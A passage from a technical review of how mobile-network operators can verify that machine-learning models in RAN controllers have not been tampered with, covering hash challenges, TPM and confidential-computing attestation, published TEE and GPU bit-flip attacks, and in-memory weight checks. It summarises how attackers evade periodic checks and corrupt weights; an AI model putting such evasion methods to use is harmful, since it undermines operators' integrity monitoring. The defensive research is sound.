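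In the 2025 FlexRIC paper, the team proposed monitoring the xApp's behaviour, such as its execution patterns, but warned that this requires profiling and can cause false alarms. In the 2026 FlexRIC paper, Alimohammadi and colleagues also suggested timing checks and a hybrid design in which hardware roots of trust protect the most critical functions and software hashes cover the rest. They do not rely on hardware everywhere because RICs run on mixed, virtualised servers that may not all have the same security features.

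Hybrid attestation helps because it separates the measuring code from the software it measures. *Remote Attestation* (2021) describes a design that keeps the measuring code in read-only storage and lets only that code use the secret key needed for a valid answer. An attacker therefore cannot forge an answer just by having a clean copy of the xApp.

A simpler change would be to let the RIC platform or the operating system read the xApp's memory directly. On Linux, a process with suitable rights can inspect another process's memory map. An altered xApp could then no longer control which copy is hashed, and any code it ran from an unexpected executable region would be visible. The host would have to be intact, and the process with access to every xApp's memory would itself need protection. Still, this seems better than trusting an agent inside the suspect application.

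### The cost of a check and the time between checks

At 0.67 ms per MB, checking 100 MB takes 67 ms and checking 16 GB takes about 11 seconds. The 16 GB estimate extrapolates far beyond the sizes tested and may be too low. At the same rate, 100 GB would take 67 seconds, but Spoczynski and Melara estimate several minutes for SHA-256 on an ordinary processor.

How often the RIC checks an xApp usually matters more than how long each check takes. If an attacker alters an xApp at a random moment and the RIC checks it every five seconds, the next check starts 2.5 seconds later on average and 5 seconds later at most. In 2.5 seconds, an xApp on a 10 ms loop makes 250 decisions, while one on a 1 s loop makes two or three. Checking 100 MB then takes long enough for the xApp on the 10 ms loop to make about seven more decisions.

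The policies proposed in 2026 would allow the operator to wait for repeated failures before acting, which would lengthen the delay. Requiring three failures in a row would add two intervals, bringing the average delay to 12.5 seconds, or 1,250 decisions on a 10 ms loop. Since a hash comparison produces almost no random errors, an immediate second challenge would be a better way to confirm a failure.

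The table assumes an operator lets the checks use 1 per cent of the time on one processor core. The last two columns give the average number of decisions an altered xApp makes before the next check starts.

| Memory checked | Time per check | Interval | Average wait | Decisions, 10 ms loop | Decisions, 1 s loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 MB | 5.7 ms | 0.57 s | 0.28 s | 28 | Fewer than 1 |
| 16 MB | 10.7 ms | 1.1 s | 0.54 s | 54 | Fewer than 1 |
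| 100 MB | 67 ms | 6.7 s | 3.4 s | 335 | 3 |
| 16 GB | 11 s | 18 min | 9 min | 55,000 | 550 |

A 16 GB model is unlikely to run on a 10 ms loop, but the exposure is long even on a 1 s loop. The SMO could reduce the RIC's work by calculating a list of seeds and correct answers in advance on another machine. The RIC would use each pair once and would have to keep the list secret from the xApp. Checking every five seconds uses 17,280 pairs a day, which occupy about 1.1 MB if each seed and hash is 32 bytes.

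### Measuring memory while the xApp keeps working

Long checks can also delay the xApp. *SMARM+* (Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon, 2026) explains that traditional attestation stops all other software during the measurement, because otherwise malicious code could move from unmeasured memory to memory already measured. A 6 ms pause might fit within a 10 ms loop, but a 67 ms pause would hold up six or seven rounds, and no control application could stop for 11 seconds.

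They study a method called SMARM, which divides the memory into blocks, measures them in a secret random order and lets other programs run between blocks. Suppose there are n blocks and the malicious code fits into one of them. If it moves after every measurement, it has a 1 in n chance of being in the next block to be measured. Its chance of escaping the whole pass is therefore:

(1 − 1/n)ⁿ ≈ 0.37 for large n

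Seven passes reduce this to 0.37⁷, or less than 0.1 per cent, but take seven times as long. At the FlexRIC rate, seven passes over 100 MB would take about half a second of computing time. The method also needs protected memory for the key and the secret order. Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon tested it on microcontrollers, the small processors used in connected devices, so its performance on a RIC is unknown.

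### Irregular, staggered and risk-based schedules

An attacker can also alter a model briefly and restore it before the next check. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020) points out that existing schemes for simple devices do not detect changes made before the measurement begins. If the checks run on a fixed schedule, an attacker who knows the timing could avoid all of them.

Checking at irregular, unpredictable intervals makes it harder to alter the weights between checks without detection. If altered weights stay in place for one second and checks come every five seconds on average, the chance of a check during that second is about 20 per cent. Over ten separate changes, the chance of catching at least one is about 89 per cent. These figures assume that the check covers the weights and that the agent is intact, since a compromised agent could restore the original weights when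 the challenge arrives.

*ERASMUS* (2017), a design for unattended devices, also favours checks at irregular intervals, and it allows checks on request, for instance just before or after a software update. On a RIC, a check straight after an update would show whether the operator had installed the matching reference.

If a RIC hosts many xApps, the operator can stagger the checks. Checking twenty xApps of 16 MB each takes about 214 ms of computation every five seconds. Running all the checks together could delay other work, while starting one every 250 ms splits the load into pieces of about 11 ms. Either way, the checks use 4.3 per cent of one core's time. Alimohammadi and colleagues recommend staggering but have not yet tested it with many xApps or under heavy network load.

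The operator can also set the intervals according to risk. In 2025 Alimohammadi and colleagues suggested checking xApps that control mobility or radio resources more often than those that only monitor the network. Suppose five of the twenty xApps control traffic, and the RIC checks those every two seconds and the other fifteen every 30 seconds. The total load falls to 3.2 per cent. The average wait drops from 2.5 seconds to 1 second for the control xApps but rises to 15 seconds for the monitoring xApps. That may be too long for a monitoring xApp whose results other xApps use, because altering it could mislead all of them.

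## Hardware evidence that the right model is loaded

Hash challenges, like every other software check, can give false results if an attacker controls the operating system. The root of trust therefore has to be something that code running on the machine cannot change, usually a chip or part of a chip that has its own secret key.

### Measured boot with a TPM

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip, or an equivalent function inside the processor. As *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* (2020) explains, it stores keys and keeps hashes of code or data in special registers. Software can't write a value of its choice to these registers. It can only extend them with a new measurement:

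new value = hash(old value, measurement)

In measured boot, each component hashes the next one and extends a register with the hash before starting it. The firmware measures the boot loader, for example, and the boot loader measures the operating system's kernel. Nothing runs early enough to measure the first piece of firmware, so that piece is part of the root of trust.

The toy rule from the hash tree (3 times the left value plus 7 times the right value, keeping the last two digits) shows how this works. A register starts at 0, and the measurements of the firmware, boot loader and kernel are 25, 41 and 60. The register goes to 75, then 12, then 56. If an attacker alters the boot loader so that its measurement becomes 42, the register goes to 75, then 19, then 77. The altered boot loader cannot undo its own measurement, because the firmware recorded it before the boot loader ran. It can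 add more measurements, but with a secure hash nobody can find any that bring the register to 56.

Measured boot does not stop altered software from starting. It only produces a record, which another system has to judge. IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, also known as RFC 9334, comes from the body that writes internet standards. To the attester and the verifier it adds a third role, the relying party, which uses the verifier's result to make a decision. For the traffic-steering xApp, the attester could be the O-Cloud server, the verifier a service run by the operator, and the relying party the SMO. One round then has six steps:

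1. The verifier sends the server a random number.
2. The server's TPM signs this number and the register values with a key that never leaves the chip. The signed message is a quote.
3. The server returns the quote with a log of everything it measured.
4. The verifier checks the signature, repeats the extend calculation for every log entry and confirms that it arrives at the signed register values.
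5. The verifier compares the log entries with its reference measurements.
6. The verifier sends its result to the SMO, which decides whether the xApp may keep steering traffic.

The log can come from an untrusted server, because any change to it would produce different register values. But the verifier also needs trusted information from elsewhere. The IETF draft *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) lists endorsements and reference values among this information. An endorsement might be the chip maker's certificate for a TPM's key. The reference value for a model can come from its signed manifest.

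### From the model file to the accelerator

Linux can continue the chain after boot with its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). When a program opens a file covered by IMA's policy, IMA hashes the file, adds the hash to the log and extends a TPM register. A common built-in policy covers programs, libraries and any file that the administrator account reads. An xApp that runs under an ordinary account, which is generally safer, could therefore load its weights without IMA measuring them. To prevent this, the operator has to add a rule for model files.

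A standard IMA log entry records a file's hash and path but not the container that opened it. If two xApps in separate containers on one server each open a file called /model/weights.bin, the log will contain both hashes but will not show which xApp loaded which model. The operator can add a container identifier to the log entries or give each model file a unique path. A more thorough solution is to run each important xApp in its own virtual machine, with separate measurements.

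IMA doesn't measure the later copies of the weights, in memory and on the GPU.

| Stage | What the TPM evidence covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The server starts | Firmware, boot loader and kernel | Flaws in approved software |
| The container starts | Program files, as the system opens them | Which container opened which file |
| The xApp opens the weights file | The file's hash, if the policy includes it | Changes to the copy in memory |
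| The library prepares the weights | Nothing | Errors or tampering during conversion |
| The driver copies the weights to the GPU | Nothing | Changes on the way or in GPU memory |
| The xApp makes decisions | Nothing new | Later writes and memory faults |

A quote signed today may therefore contain a measurement of the weights from three months ago. The random number proves that the signature is new, but the measurement dates from the last time the xApp opened the file. Requesting quotes more often would reveal a replaced file sooner, though only after a program had opened it, and would not reveal a change made in memory.

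Researchers have applied some of this to O-RAN. The framework in *Closing the Visibility Gap* (2025) attests the configuration and selected operating states of radio units, the parts of a base station that send and receive radio signals. A TPM protects the attestation keys, and measured boot or IMA checks the framework's own software at launch. The framework doesn't record every state during operation because the overhead would conflict with O-RAN's limits on delay. The FlexRIC prototypes measure an xApp's code but use no security hardware. No published O-RAN or 5G prototype appears to include model weights in hardware-backed evidence, even though IMA could already measure a weights file.

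### Confidential virtual machines and GPUs

A TPM records what the server loaded but does not protect memory from the host. A TEE adds this protection. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, the main versions for servers, encrypt the memory of an entire virtual machine and isolate it from the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. The processor also hashes the virtual machine's initial contents and signs a report containing this hash, called the launch measurement.

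The launch measurement usually covers little more than the virtual machine's firmware, because the operating system and the weights load later. TDX has additional registers that software in the virtual machine can extend in the same way as a TPM's. The program that loads the model can hash the weights and extend one of these registers with the hash before using the model. Alternatively, the operator can encrypt the weights file and release the key only to a virtual machine whose evidence passes verification. If the encryption also protects integrity, the virtual machine will reject an altered file.

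Confidential GPU computing extends the isolation to the accelerator. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a chain that combines a TDX quote with an attestation report from the GPU. The GPU releases its session keys only after the whole chain passes, and encryption protects the data between the processor and the GPU. The GPU's report covers its identity, firmware and mode but not the weights, so the virtual machine still has to hash the weights before sending them. Together, these measures cover the two transfer stages that a TPM misses.

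The launch measurement doesn't cover changes made from inside the virtual machine. If the xApp has a flaw that lets an attacker run code in it, the attacker can alter the weights in memory without changing the measurement.

### The cost for large and small models

Published measurements of confidential GPU inference differ widely, and all are for large language models. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the confidential-computing company Confidential.ai, measured a throughput loss on NVIDIA's B200 of about 1 to 3 per cent with well-configured software and 30 to 40 per cent with standard software. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) reports losses of 4 to 8 per cent on the older H100.

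Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, report larger throughput gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 per cent for two models, but they divide the difference by the slower speed. As a share of normal throughput, the losses are 15 and 17.5 per cent. The delay before the first output rose by 22 to 28 per cent. For similar single-GPU systems, they recommend initially reserving 15 to 25 per cent more capacity, then testing with real traffic.

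These percentages don't apply directly to a small network model. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that the overhead on an H200 is highest for small inputs and small batches, because the GPU spends less time on arithmetic. A traffic-steering model that handles one set of measurements at a time is close to this worst case.

The absolute delay can still be acceptable. Asad and Grunseid found that each request to the GPU to run an operation took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, compared with 3.45 normally. If a small model needs 20 such requests per decision, the requests take 314 microseconds instead of 69. That is more than four times as long but only about 3 per cent of a 10 ms control loop. Combining the requests reduces the delay. In a synthetic test with about 181 requests per step, it cut the slowdown from 141 to 4 per cent.

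A model this small may not need a GPU. Chrapek and Copik conclude that TEEs on ordinary processors can be cheaper or more secure than GPU TEEs, and keeping the model on the processor also means the evidence doesn't have to cover a transfer to the GPU. Attestation added nothing to inference time in the EnclaveX tests, but it does take time at startup, which Asad and Grunseid did not measure.

### Models in phones and modems

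Phones have similar hardware, but an operator can make little use of it. Most smartphones have a TEE, and their chips start only system software signed by the manufacturer. Many Android phones can also produce a signed statement about how the phone started and which security updates it has. The modem usually has its own processor and signed firmware.

If the channel-state encoder is part of that firmware, the signature check at startup covers it. An encoder that arrives separately over the air needs its own signature, which the modem has to check before use. Both checks happen inside the phone, and the base station receives no evidence of the result. Katsis and colleagues note that neither 3GPP nor O-RAN defines attestation for user equipment and that some devices have no TEE. This gap affects simple connected sensors more than recent smartphones.

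Attestation also raises a privacy problem, because a device that always signs with the same key is easy to track. The operator already knows who its subscribers are, but a company that supplies encoders may not. The 2020 survey describes a TPM scheme that hides which device in a group signed the evidence, but notes that such schemes are complex and hard to deploy in large networks.

### Published weaknesses in TEEs

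Researchers have broken TEEs several times in laboratory tests. Some of these attacks, such as TEE.fail, published in October 2025, require physical access to the server. TEE.fail uses a device that costs less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek, and attaches to the memory connection. The attack extracted attestation keys from Intel systems, which an attacker can use to put a genuine signature on false evidence. On AMD SEV-SNP, it exposed other secrets but not the attestation keys. It also defeated NVIDIA's GPU attestation, because that relies on the confidential virtual machine.

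*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) found that the processor can confirm that memory is encrypted but not that it is current, so an attacker can make a protected machine use old data. The attack needs a device costing under $200, brief physical access and control of the server's software. On Intel's TDX, the team overwrote a launch measurement so that a virtual machine under an attacker's control could pass as a trusted one, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). The effect on AMD's SEV-SNP was more limited. Asad and Grunseid describe TDX as detecting replayed memory, but their study assumed the security guarantees, and DDRop contradicts this one.

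Intel and AMD do not promise that their products will resist such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) restates that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same reason for not planning a fix for a related attack. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that both companies responded to DDRop in the same way and that a simple software patch is not feasible. The exclusion is reasonable for a guarded data centre, but mobile operators also have servers at base-station sites, some in street cabinets or on rooftops.

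Other attacks require only control of the host's software, which TEEs are supposed to withstand. According to Tom's Hardware, Fabricked, disclosed in April 2026, lets a malicious host read and write memory protected by SEV-SNP and forge attestation reports. In November 2026, Khandelwal reported two more attacks on SEV-SNP in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*. Skyfall lets an attacker read protected data. Mior also lets the attacker change memory and forge the signed attestation report, but it requires control of the server's startup firmware as well as its hypervisor.

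The vendors treat software weaknesses differently from physical ones. AMD rated the StackWarp software flaw as low severity and told SecurityWeek that server patches had been available since July 2025. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to a method of inferring data from a protected machine by observing its use of shared hardware. The method threatens a model's secrecy more than its integrity, and Intel recommends countermeasures in the software inside the TEE. In November 2026 Intel and AMD disclosed over 200 vulnerabilities, including critical flaws in TDX software. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) notes that some fixes were still pending.

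Hardware attestation protects against an attacker who controls the host only if the processor's firmware is sound. The verifier should reject reports from firmware versions with known flaws and keep its list of revoked keys up to date. TEE.fail demonstrated a program that issued fake evidence with a genuine key, and Intel then updated its revocation lists. A verifier that uses an old copy of the list still accepts the fake evidence.

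Genuine evidence can also come from the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research into attested TLS, which combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker could show the client evidence from a sound server while diverting the client's data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. Unlike a cloud customer, an operator can record each server's hardware key at installation. A verifier that accepts only the key registered for a site should make diversion harder.

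### Who checks the verifier

An attacker who controls the verifier can make it approve any model. In the design by Alimohammadi and colleagues, the verifier is part of the RIC platform and inherits the platform's protection. This keeps the checks fast and local, but an attacker who takes over the platform's host would control both the xApp and the verifier that checks it. They suggest protecting the verifier with a TPM or TEE where one is available.

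A safer arrangement puts the verifier on separate hardware, with different administrators and no outside applications. The SMO can then require evidence from the verifier too. The operator still has to trust something, but only a small system that rarely changes and is easier to inspect than a RIC running many xApps.

The operator can also use several verifiers. If two out of three must agree, an attacker has to compromise two to get an altered model approved. If each verifier is unavailable 1 per cent of the time and the outages are independent, at least two will be available 99.97 per cent of the time. Requiring all three to agree would lower this to about 97 per cent.

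The benefit depends on how different the verifiers are, since one flaw could affect three identical copies. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) recommends supporting both Intel and AMD hardware, so that a compromise of one vendor's supply chain does not invalidate evidence from the other. Supporting both is useful against a weakness like Fabricked, which affects only AMD, and would limit the damage from TEE.fail, because the extracted attestation keys came only from Intel systems.

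Protected logs make it possible to discover a dishonest verifier later. The verifier can chain its log entries with the same formula that a TPM uses for its registers and send the latest value to the SMO every minute. If anyone later deletes or edits an entry, the chain will no longer match the values the SMO holds. The log should contain the original quotes as well as the verdicts, so that a second verifier can judge the same evidence.

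### Networks with mixed hardware

Few operators have the same security hardware on every server. *Closing the Visibility Gap* describes TPMs as increasingly common in radio access networks, so measured boot is probably the easiest place to start. TEEs need particular processors, and confidential GPU computing also needs recent accelerators.

The hardware also changes during a network's lifetime. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* (2026) reports that Intel will end SGX, an older TEE that protects selected parts of an application, and concentrate on TDX. Intel will support existing SGX systems into the early 2030s. SGX applications need special code that TDX does not require, so an operator that chose SGX will have to redesign its protection when it replaces its SGX servers.

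The SMO should not have to interpret every type of evidence. The IETF draft *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2024) defines common elements for verifiers' results, so that a relying party can apply consistent policies to different kinds of attesters and verifiers. An operator could, for example, require a TEE for xApps that control traffic and accept a TPM quote for those that only produce reports.

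Such a policy has to count missing evidence as a failure. Otherwise, an attacker with access to the SMO could move a traffic-steering xApp to a server without a TPM and avoid the check. If the operator uses software hash challenges on older servers, it should record the results as weaker evidence.

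## Checking the weights in memory during inference

Hardware evidence covers the moment a model loads, and hash challenges are at least seconds apart. The weights in memory can change between these checks. Several research teams have therefore built checks that run during inference, often on each block of weights as the processor reads it. Most of these checks look for bit flips from memory faults.

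### What one flipped bit does to a weight

To save memory, many models store each weight as an 8-bit whole number between −128 and 127. The lower seven bits are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, and the highest bit is worth −128. The weight 5 is stored as 00000101. Flipping its lowest bit changes it to 4, which hardly matters, but flipping its highest bit changes it to 10000101, or −123.

Suppose an artificial neuron multiplies four inputs, each equal to 1, by the weights 5, −7, 12 and 20 and adds the results. The total is 30 before the flip and −98 after it. In a network that replaces negative totals with zero, as many do, the next layer would receive 0 instead of 30.

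Which bits are flipped matters more than how many. In *RADAR*, Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) tested ResNet-18, an image-recognition network with about 11.7 million weights. Ten flips, selected by analysing the model, cut its accuracy on ImageNet photographs from about 70 per cent to 0.18 per cent. They cite earlier work in which 100 random flips reduced accuracy by less than 1 per cent. This suggests that accidental flips are usually harmless and that an attacker needs to know the model well, although *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) describes an attack that works without access to the weights.

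In floating-point weights, the weak spot is the highest bit of the exponent instead.

### Memory faults on graphics processors

Until 2025, researchers had demonstrated deliberate bit flips mainly in the memory of ordinary processors. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, produced them on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. They obtained eight flips across the four memory banks they tested. A single flip in the exponent of a 16-bit weight reduced accuracy by 56 to 80 per cent in five image-recognition models.

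The attack works only if the attacker can run code on the same GPU as the victim, for which ordinary user rights are enough, and the card's error-correcting code (ECC) is off. ECC stores extra check bits with the data. On these cards it can correct one flipped bit in every 16 bytes and detect two. Some cloud customers switch it off because it takes up memory and can slow the card down.

NVIDIA recommends ECC as the main defence, and ECC stopped the first GPU attacks. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, then found a way to cause far more bit flips. With ECC off, the four workstation cards they tested (the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000) had between about 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in the GPUHammer study. In 387 cases, two flips fell within the same 16 bytes, where ECC could detect but not correct them. In two cases there were three, which ECC may miss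 or "correct" to a wrong value. The A5000 accounted for most of the double flips and both of the triple ones.

The A6000 was the only card the team could test with ECC on, because the other cards belonged to a cloud provider that didn't offer the setting. They caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour. Each error makes the card unusable until someone resets it or restarts the machine, and recovery in a cloud system can take up to 20 minutes. An attacker who could resume after every restart might therefore keep the card out of service for up to a quarter of the time. Lin and colleagues also used the errors to gain full control of the machine. After detecting a double error, the card takes about 10 ms to stop, and programs can use the corrupted data in the meantime, which is long enough for an xApp on a 10 ms loop to make one decision.

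Neither study involved a mobile network. The bit flips all occurred on workstation cards with GDDR6 memory, and the accuracy losses were in image recognition. GPUHammer reports those losses with ECC off. The main GPUThor results with ECC on are crashes and attackers taking control of the machine. For an operator, the most relevant condition is probably that the attacker shares the GPU. A RIC that runs several suppliers' xApps on one GPU would give a malicious xApp the access these attacks need, whereas a GPU reserved for one trusted application would not.

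ECC is still worth switching on. It corrects single-bit flips, and the card counts each correction. A sudden rise in that count could warn the operator before an uncorrectable error occurs.

### RADAR's two-bit checksum

RADAR is an early design for checking weights during inference, and later work often compares itself with it. Li and colleagues based it on the behaviour of the strongest attack they knew. Of 1,000 bits the attack selected in ResNet-18, 913 were the highest bit of a weight. Most belonged to small weights, and they were scattered across the model. A check could therefore be very short if it concentrated on the highest bits. It has five steps:

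1. Before deployment, the software divides each layer's weights into groups. It interleaves them, which means that the members of a group come from positions far apart in the layer.
2. A secret 16-bit key determines which weights in a group have their signs reversed for the calculation. This step is called masking.
3. The software adds up the masked weights and reduces the total to a two-bit signature, which it stores in memory on the processor chip.
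4. During inference, the processor recalculates the signature whenever it fetches the weights from main memory and compares it with the stored one.
5. If the two differ, the processor sets every weight in the group to zero and continues.

The two bits of the signature come from the total, M:

S_A = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2

S_B = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod 2" gives 0 for an even number and 1 for an odd one. Flipping the highest bit of one weight changes M by 128, so S_B always changes.

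The four weights from the earlier example, 5, −7, 12 and 20, can serve as a group. In the table, the plain total is their sum, and the masked total is their sum with the sign of the second weight reversed.

| Change | Plain total | Plain signature (S_A, S_B) | Masked total | Masked signature (S_A, S_B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0, 0 | 44 | 0, 0 |
| 5 becomes −123 | −98 | 1, 1 | −84 | 1, 1 |
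| 5 becomes −123 and −7 becomes 121 | 30 | 0, 0 | −212 | 1, 0 |
| 20 becomes 84 | 94 | 0, 0 | 108 | 0, 0 |

In the third row, the plain checksum misses a pair of flips. One lowers the total by 128 and the other raises it by 128, so the total is still 30. Reversing the second weight's sign makes both flips lower the total, so the signature changes.

With a random masking key, two highest-bit flips in the same group still cancel out and go undetected half the time, but an attacker without the key cannot tell which pairs will cancel. Interleaving also hides from the attacker which weights share a group.

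In the last row, the second-highest bit of the weight 20 flips, and neither signature changes. Li and colleagues propose a third signature bit, ⌊M/64⌋ mod 2, for such cases. In the masked example, it would change from 0 to 1. They consider this third bit optional because an attacker restricted to the second-highest bit of each weight needs about 30 flips, instead of 10, to do similar damage to a smaller network, ResNet-20.

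### Accuracy after zeroing a group

On ResNet-18, RADAR detected an average of 9.6 out of 10 flips. Setting a whole group to zero changes most weights only slightly, because they are already close to zero. In the example, it changes the four weights by 5, 7, 12 and 20, while the flip changed one of them by 128.

| Model and group size | Accuracy before the attack | After 10 flips | After zeroing |
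|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 128 weights | 69.79% | 0.18% | 66.33% |
| ResNet-18, 256 weights | 69.79% | 0.18% | 64.96% |
| ResNet-18, 512 weights | 69.79% | 0.18% | 60.69% |
| ResNet-20, 8 weights | 90.15% | 18.01% | 81.07% |

These figures are for interleaved groups. The paper's abstract claims a recovery to above 69 per cent for ResNet-18, but its detailed results do not support this. The best figure after ten flips is 66.33 per cent.

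Smaller groups preserve more accuracy but need more signatures. For ResNet-18, the signatures take up 5.6 KB with groups of 512 weights, so groups of 128 would need about 22 KB. With groups of 512, the check added 1.83 per cent to the inference time. A cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a stronger standard checksum, added almost 10 per cent and took up 36.4 KB. These times come from a simulation of a small 1 GHz processor on which one inference takes more than three seconds, so they are a poor guide to the delay on a modern accelerator.

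The zeroed model is no longer the approved one, so its weights will fail a hash check. Zeroing can keep a service running for a short time, but the operator still has to reload clean weights.

Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the checksum but not its secrets. This attacker adds ten more flips in the opposite direction to try to cancel the first ten. Detection fell sharply without interleaving, but stayed close to the level for the ordinary attack when interleaving was used. The design assumes that the attacker can't change the on-chip memory or the operating system's kernel. It therefore covers memory faults and some writes to process memory, but not an attacker who controls the host.

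### Parity hidden in the weights

Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, store the check bits in the weights, so the bits need no separate storage. Flipping the lowest bit of an 8-bit weight changes the weight by only 1, so a model can usually do without that bit's original value. Hardware detects errors and software corrects them.

The software part first finds the layers where errors do the most damage. It then calculates error-correcting check bits, or parity, for the highest bits of those layers' weights and hides them in the low bits of other layers' weights. A secret key determines where the parity goes and which weights share a codeword, a set of bits that the software checks and corrects together.

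The key makes a large difference when an attacker concentrates on a few places. The team attacked ResNet-18 with 500 selected flips, this time using CIFAR-10, a simpler image collection. When neighbouring weights shared codewords, 22 codewords had more errors than the code could correct, and accuracy was 10.1 per cent. Scattering the weights with the key left no codeword with more than three errors, and accuracy returned to 94.9 per cent. However, the software protected only a tenth of the weights in these tests. On ImageNet it corrected every codeword, but accuracy was still 1.5 per cent because the attack had also damaged unprotected weights.

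For the hardware part, Rahaman and colleagues compare two designs that check blocks of 16 weights as the accelerator reads them.

Design A treats the upper seven bits of each of the 16 weights as data, 112 bits in total. It calculates 14 parity bits from them, combines these with a secret sequence so that they look random in memory, and stores the result in the lowest bits of 14 of the weights. When the accelerator reads the block, the checker removes the secret sequence and tests whether the parity bits still match the data.

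Design B multiplies each weight by a secret +1 or −1 and adds the results, much like RADAR's masking. It divides the possible totals into numbered intervals of 64 values and encodes one hidden bit by whether the total's interval number is odd or even. The masked total of 44 from the earlier example lies in interval 1, which runs from 32 to 95. If 20 becomes 84, the total rises to 108, in interval 2, and the design detects the change from odd to even. If 5 becomes −123, the total falls to −84, in interval −1, which is also odd, so the design misses the change.

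This happens whenever the highest bit flips, because a change of 128 moves the total by exactly two intervals. The team injected 8,774 faults at each bit position, one per block.

| Flipped bit | Change in the weight | Detected by Design A | Detected by Design B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (the highest, or sign bit) | 128 | 100% | 0% |
| 6 | 64 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 32 | 100% | 50.4% |
| 4 | 16 | 100% | 23.4% |
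| 3 | 8 | 100% | 11.3% |
| 2 | 4 | 100% | 6.1% |
| 1 | 2 | 100% | 2.9% |
| 0 (the lowest) | 1 | 100% | 1.4% |

Design B therefore misses the flips that caused most of the damage in the RADAR experiments, so the team chose Design A as its main version.

Design A detects any change of up to four bits in a block. Changes to five or more bits can go undetected if the pattern of changes is itself valid under the code. The secret sequence doesn't prevent this, although Rahaman and colleagues argue that an attacker can't forge the parity without it. The checker removes the sequence before the test, so a valid pattern passes whatever the sequence was. Design A should work well against a few bit flips, but it is weaker than a cryptographic check against an attacker who knows the code and can write any bits they choose.

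The checker adds 0.41 per cent to the accelerator's area and does not make it wait any extra clock cycles. It only raises a flag, so the accelerator may already have used the altered weights by the time the software responds. The team rejected a version that corrects errors in hardware because it needed a buffer as large as the whole weight file and, when there were more errors than it could correct, silently wrote wrong values in 44 to 47 per cent of blocks. The results come from synthesised and simulated hardware, not a finished chip, running a small network with 140,384 weights.

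An operator would have to embed the parity before signing the model, because embedding changes the weights and therefore their hash.

### Monitoring the results of each layer

A check can also look for the effects of altered weights. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) adds counters to the accelerator that collect statistics on each layer's outputs, such as the share of values near zero and their spread. A small neural network on the chip compares these statistics with a stored profile of the clean model. If it finds an anomaly, the system identifies the layers that differ most from the profile and resets their extreme weights to the layer's average.

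The monitor's overhead doesn't depend on the number of bit flips, whereas an error-correcting code needs more check bits for each additional error it corrects. The monitor increases energy use by less than 3 per cent and chip area by less than 4 per cent. Inference takes about 10 per cent longer, or 6.3 per cent with only 20 counters.

The system detects bit flips best when they cause a large change. For 32-bit floating-point weights, it was 95 to 98 per cent accurate on exponent flips and 90 to 93 per cent accurate on sign flips. It was only 70 to 75 per cent accurate on flips in the mantissa, the bits that hold a number's digits, and missed 15 to 20 per cent of these small changes. Rahaman and colleagues point out that such changes usually do little harm, but an attacker may be able to combine many of them.

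The repair works for image models but hardly at all for language models:

| Model | Clean accuracy | After the attack | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 0.1% | 67.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.3% | 5.2% | 72.5% |
| BERT-Large (language) | 91.0% | 1.25% | 9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (language) | 67.3% | 22.0% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (language) | 67.8% | 15.0% | 28.0% |

The average does not restore a weight's original value, and the remaining errors build up across the layers of a deep language model. Recovery was also weak for image models when the attack reversed the signs of large weights. In one such test, ResNet-18 recovered from 29.3 to only 46.9 per cent, compared with 93.1 per cent before the attack.

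False alarms could be a bigger obstacle in a mobile network. In tests with one to eight random flips, the false-alarm rate was between 2.9 and 4.2 per cent. If a traffic-steering xApp makes 100 decisions a second and the monitor judges each one, even the lower rate produces about three false alarms a second. The operator would have to combine many verdicts before acting, which would delay the response. Harmless changes in traffic may also alter the statistics, an effect the team leaves for future work.

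The team also measured detection with a larger set of classifiers running in software on a GPU, but calculated the overhead for the smaller neural network on the chip, which may be less accurate.

### Checks for large language models

Language models can have billions of weights, and *SilentStriker* (2025) says that hashing or scanning them takes too much computation to be practical. It also presents an attack that makes a model's answers wrong but keeps its sentences fluent, so looking for garbled output doesn't reveal the attack. In the SANAI tests, 160 bit flips of this kind cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on a general knowledge test from 70 to 37 per cent. SANAI's software detected the change and restored the original score.

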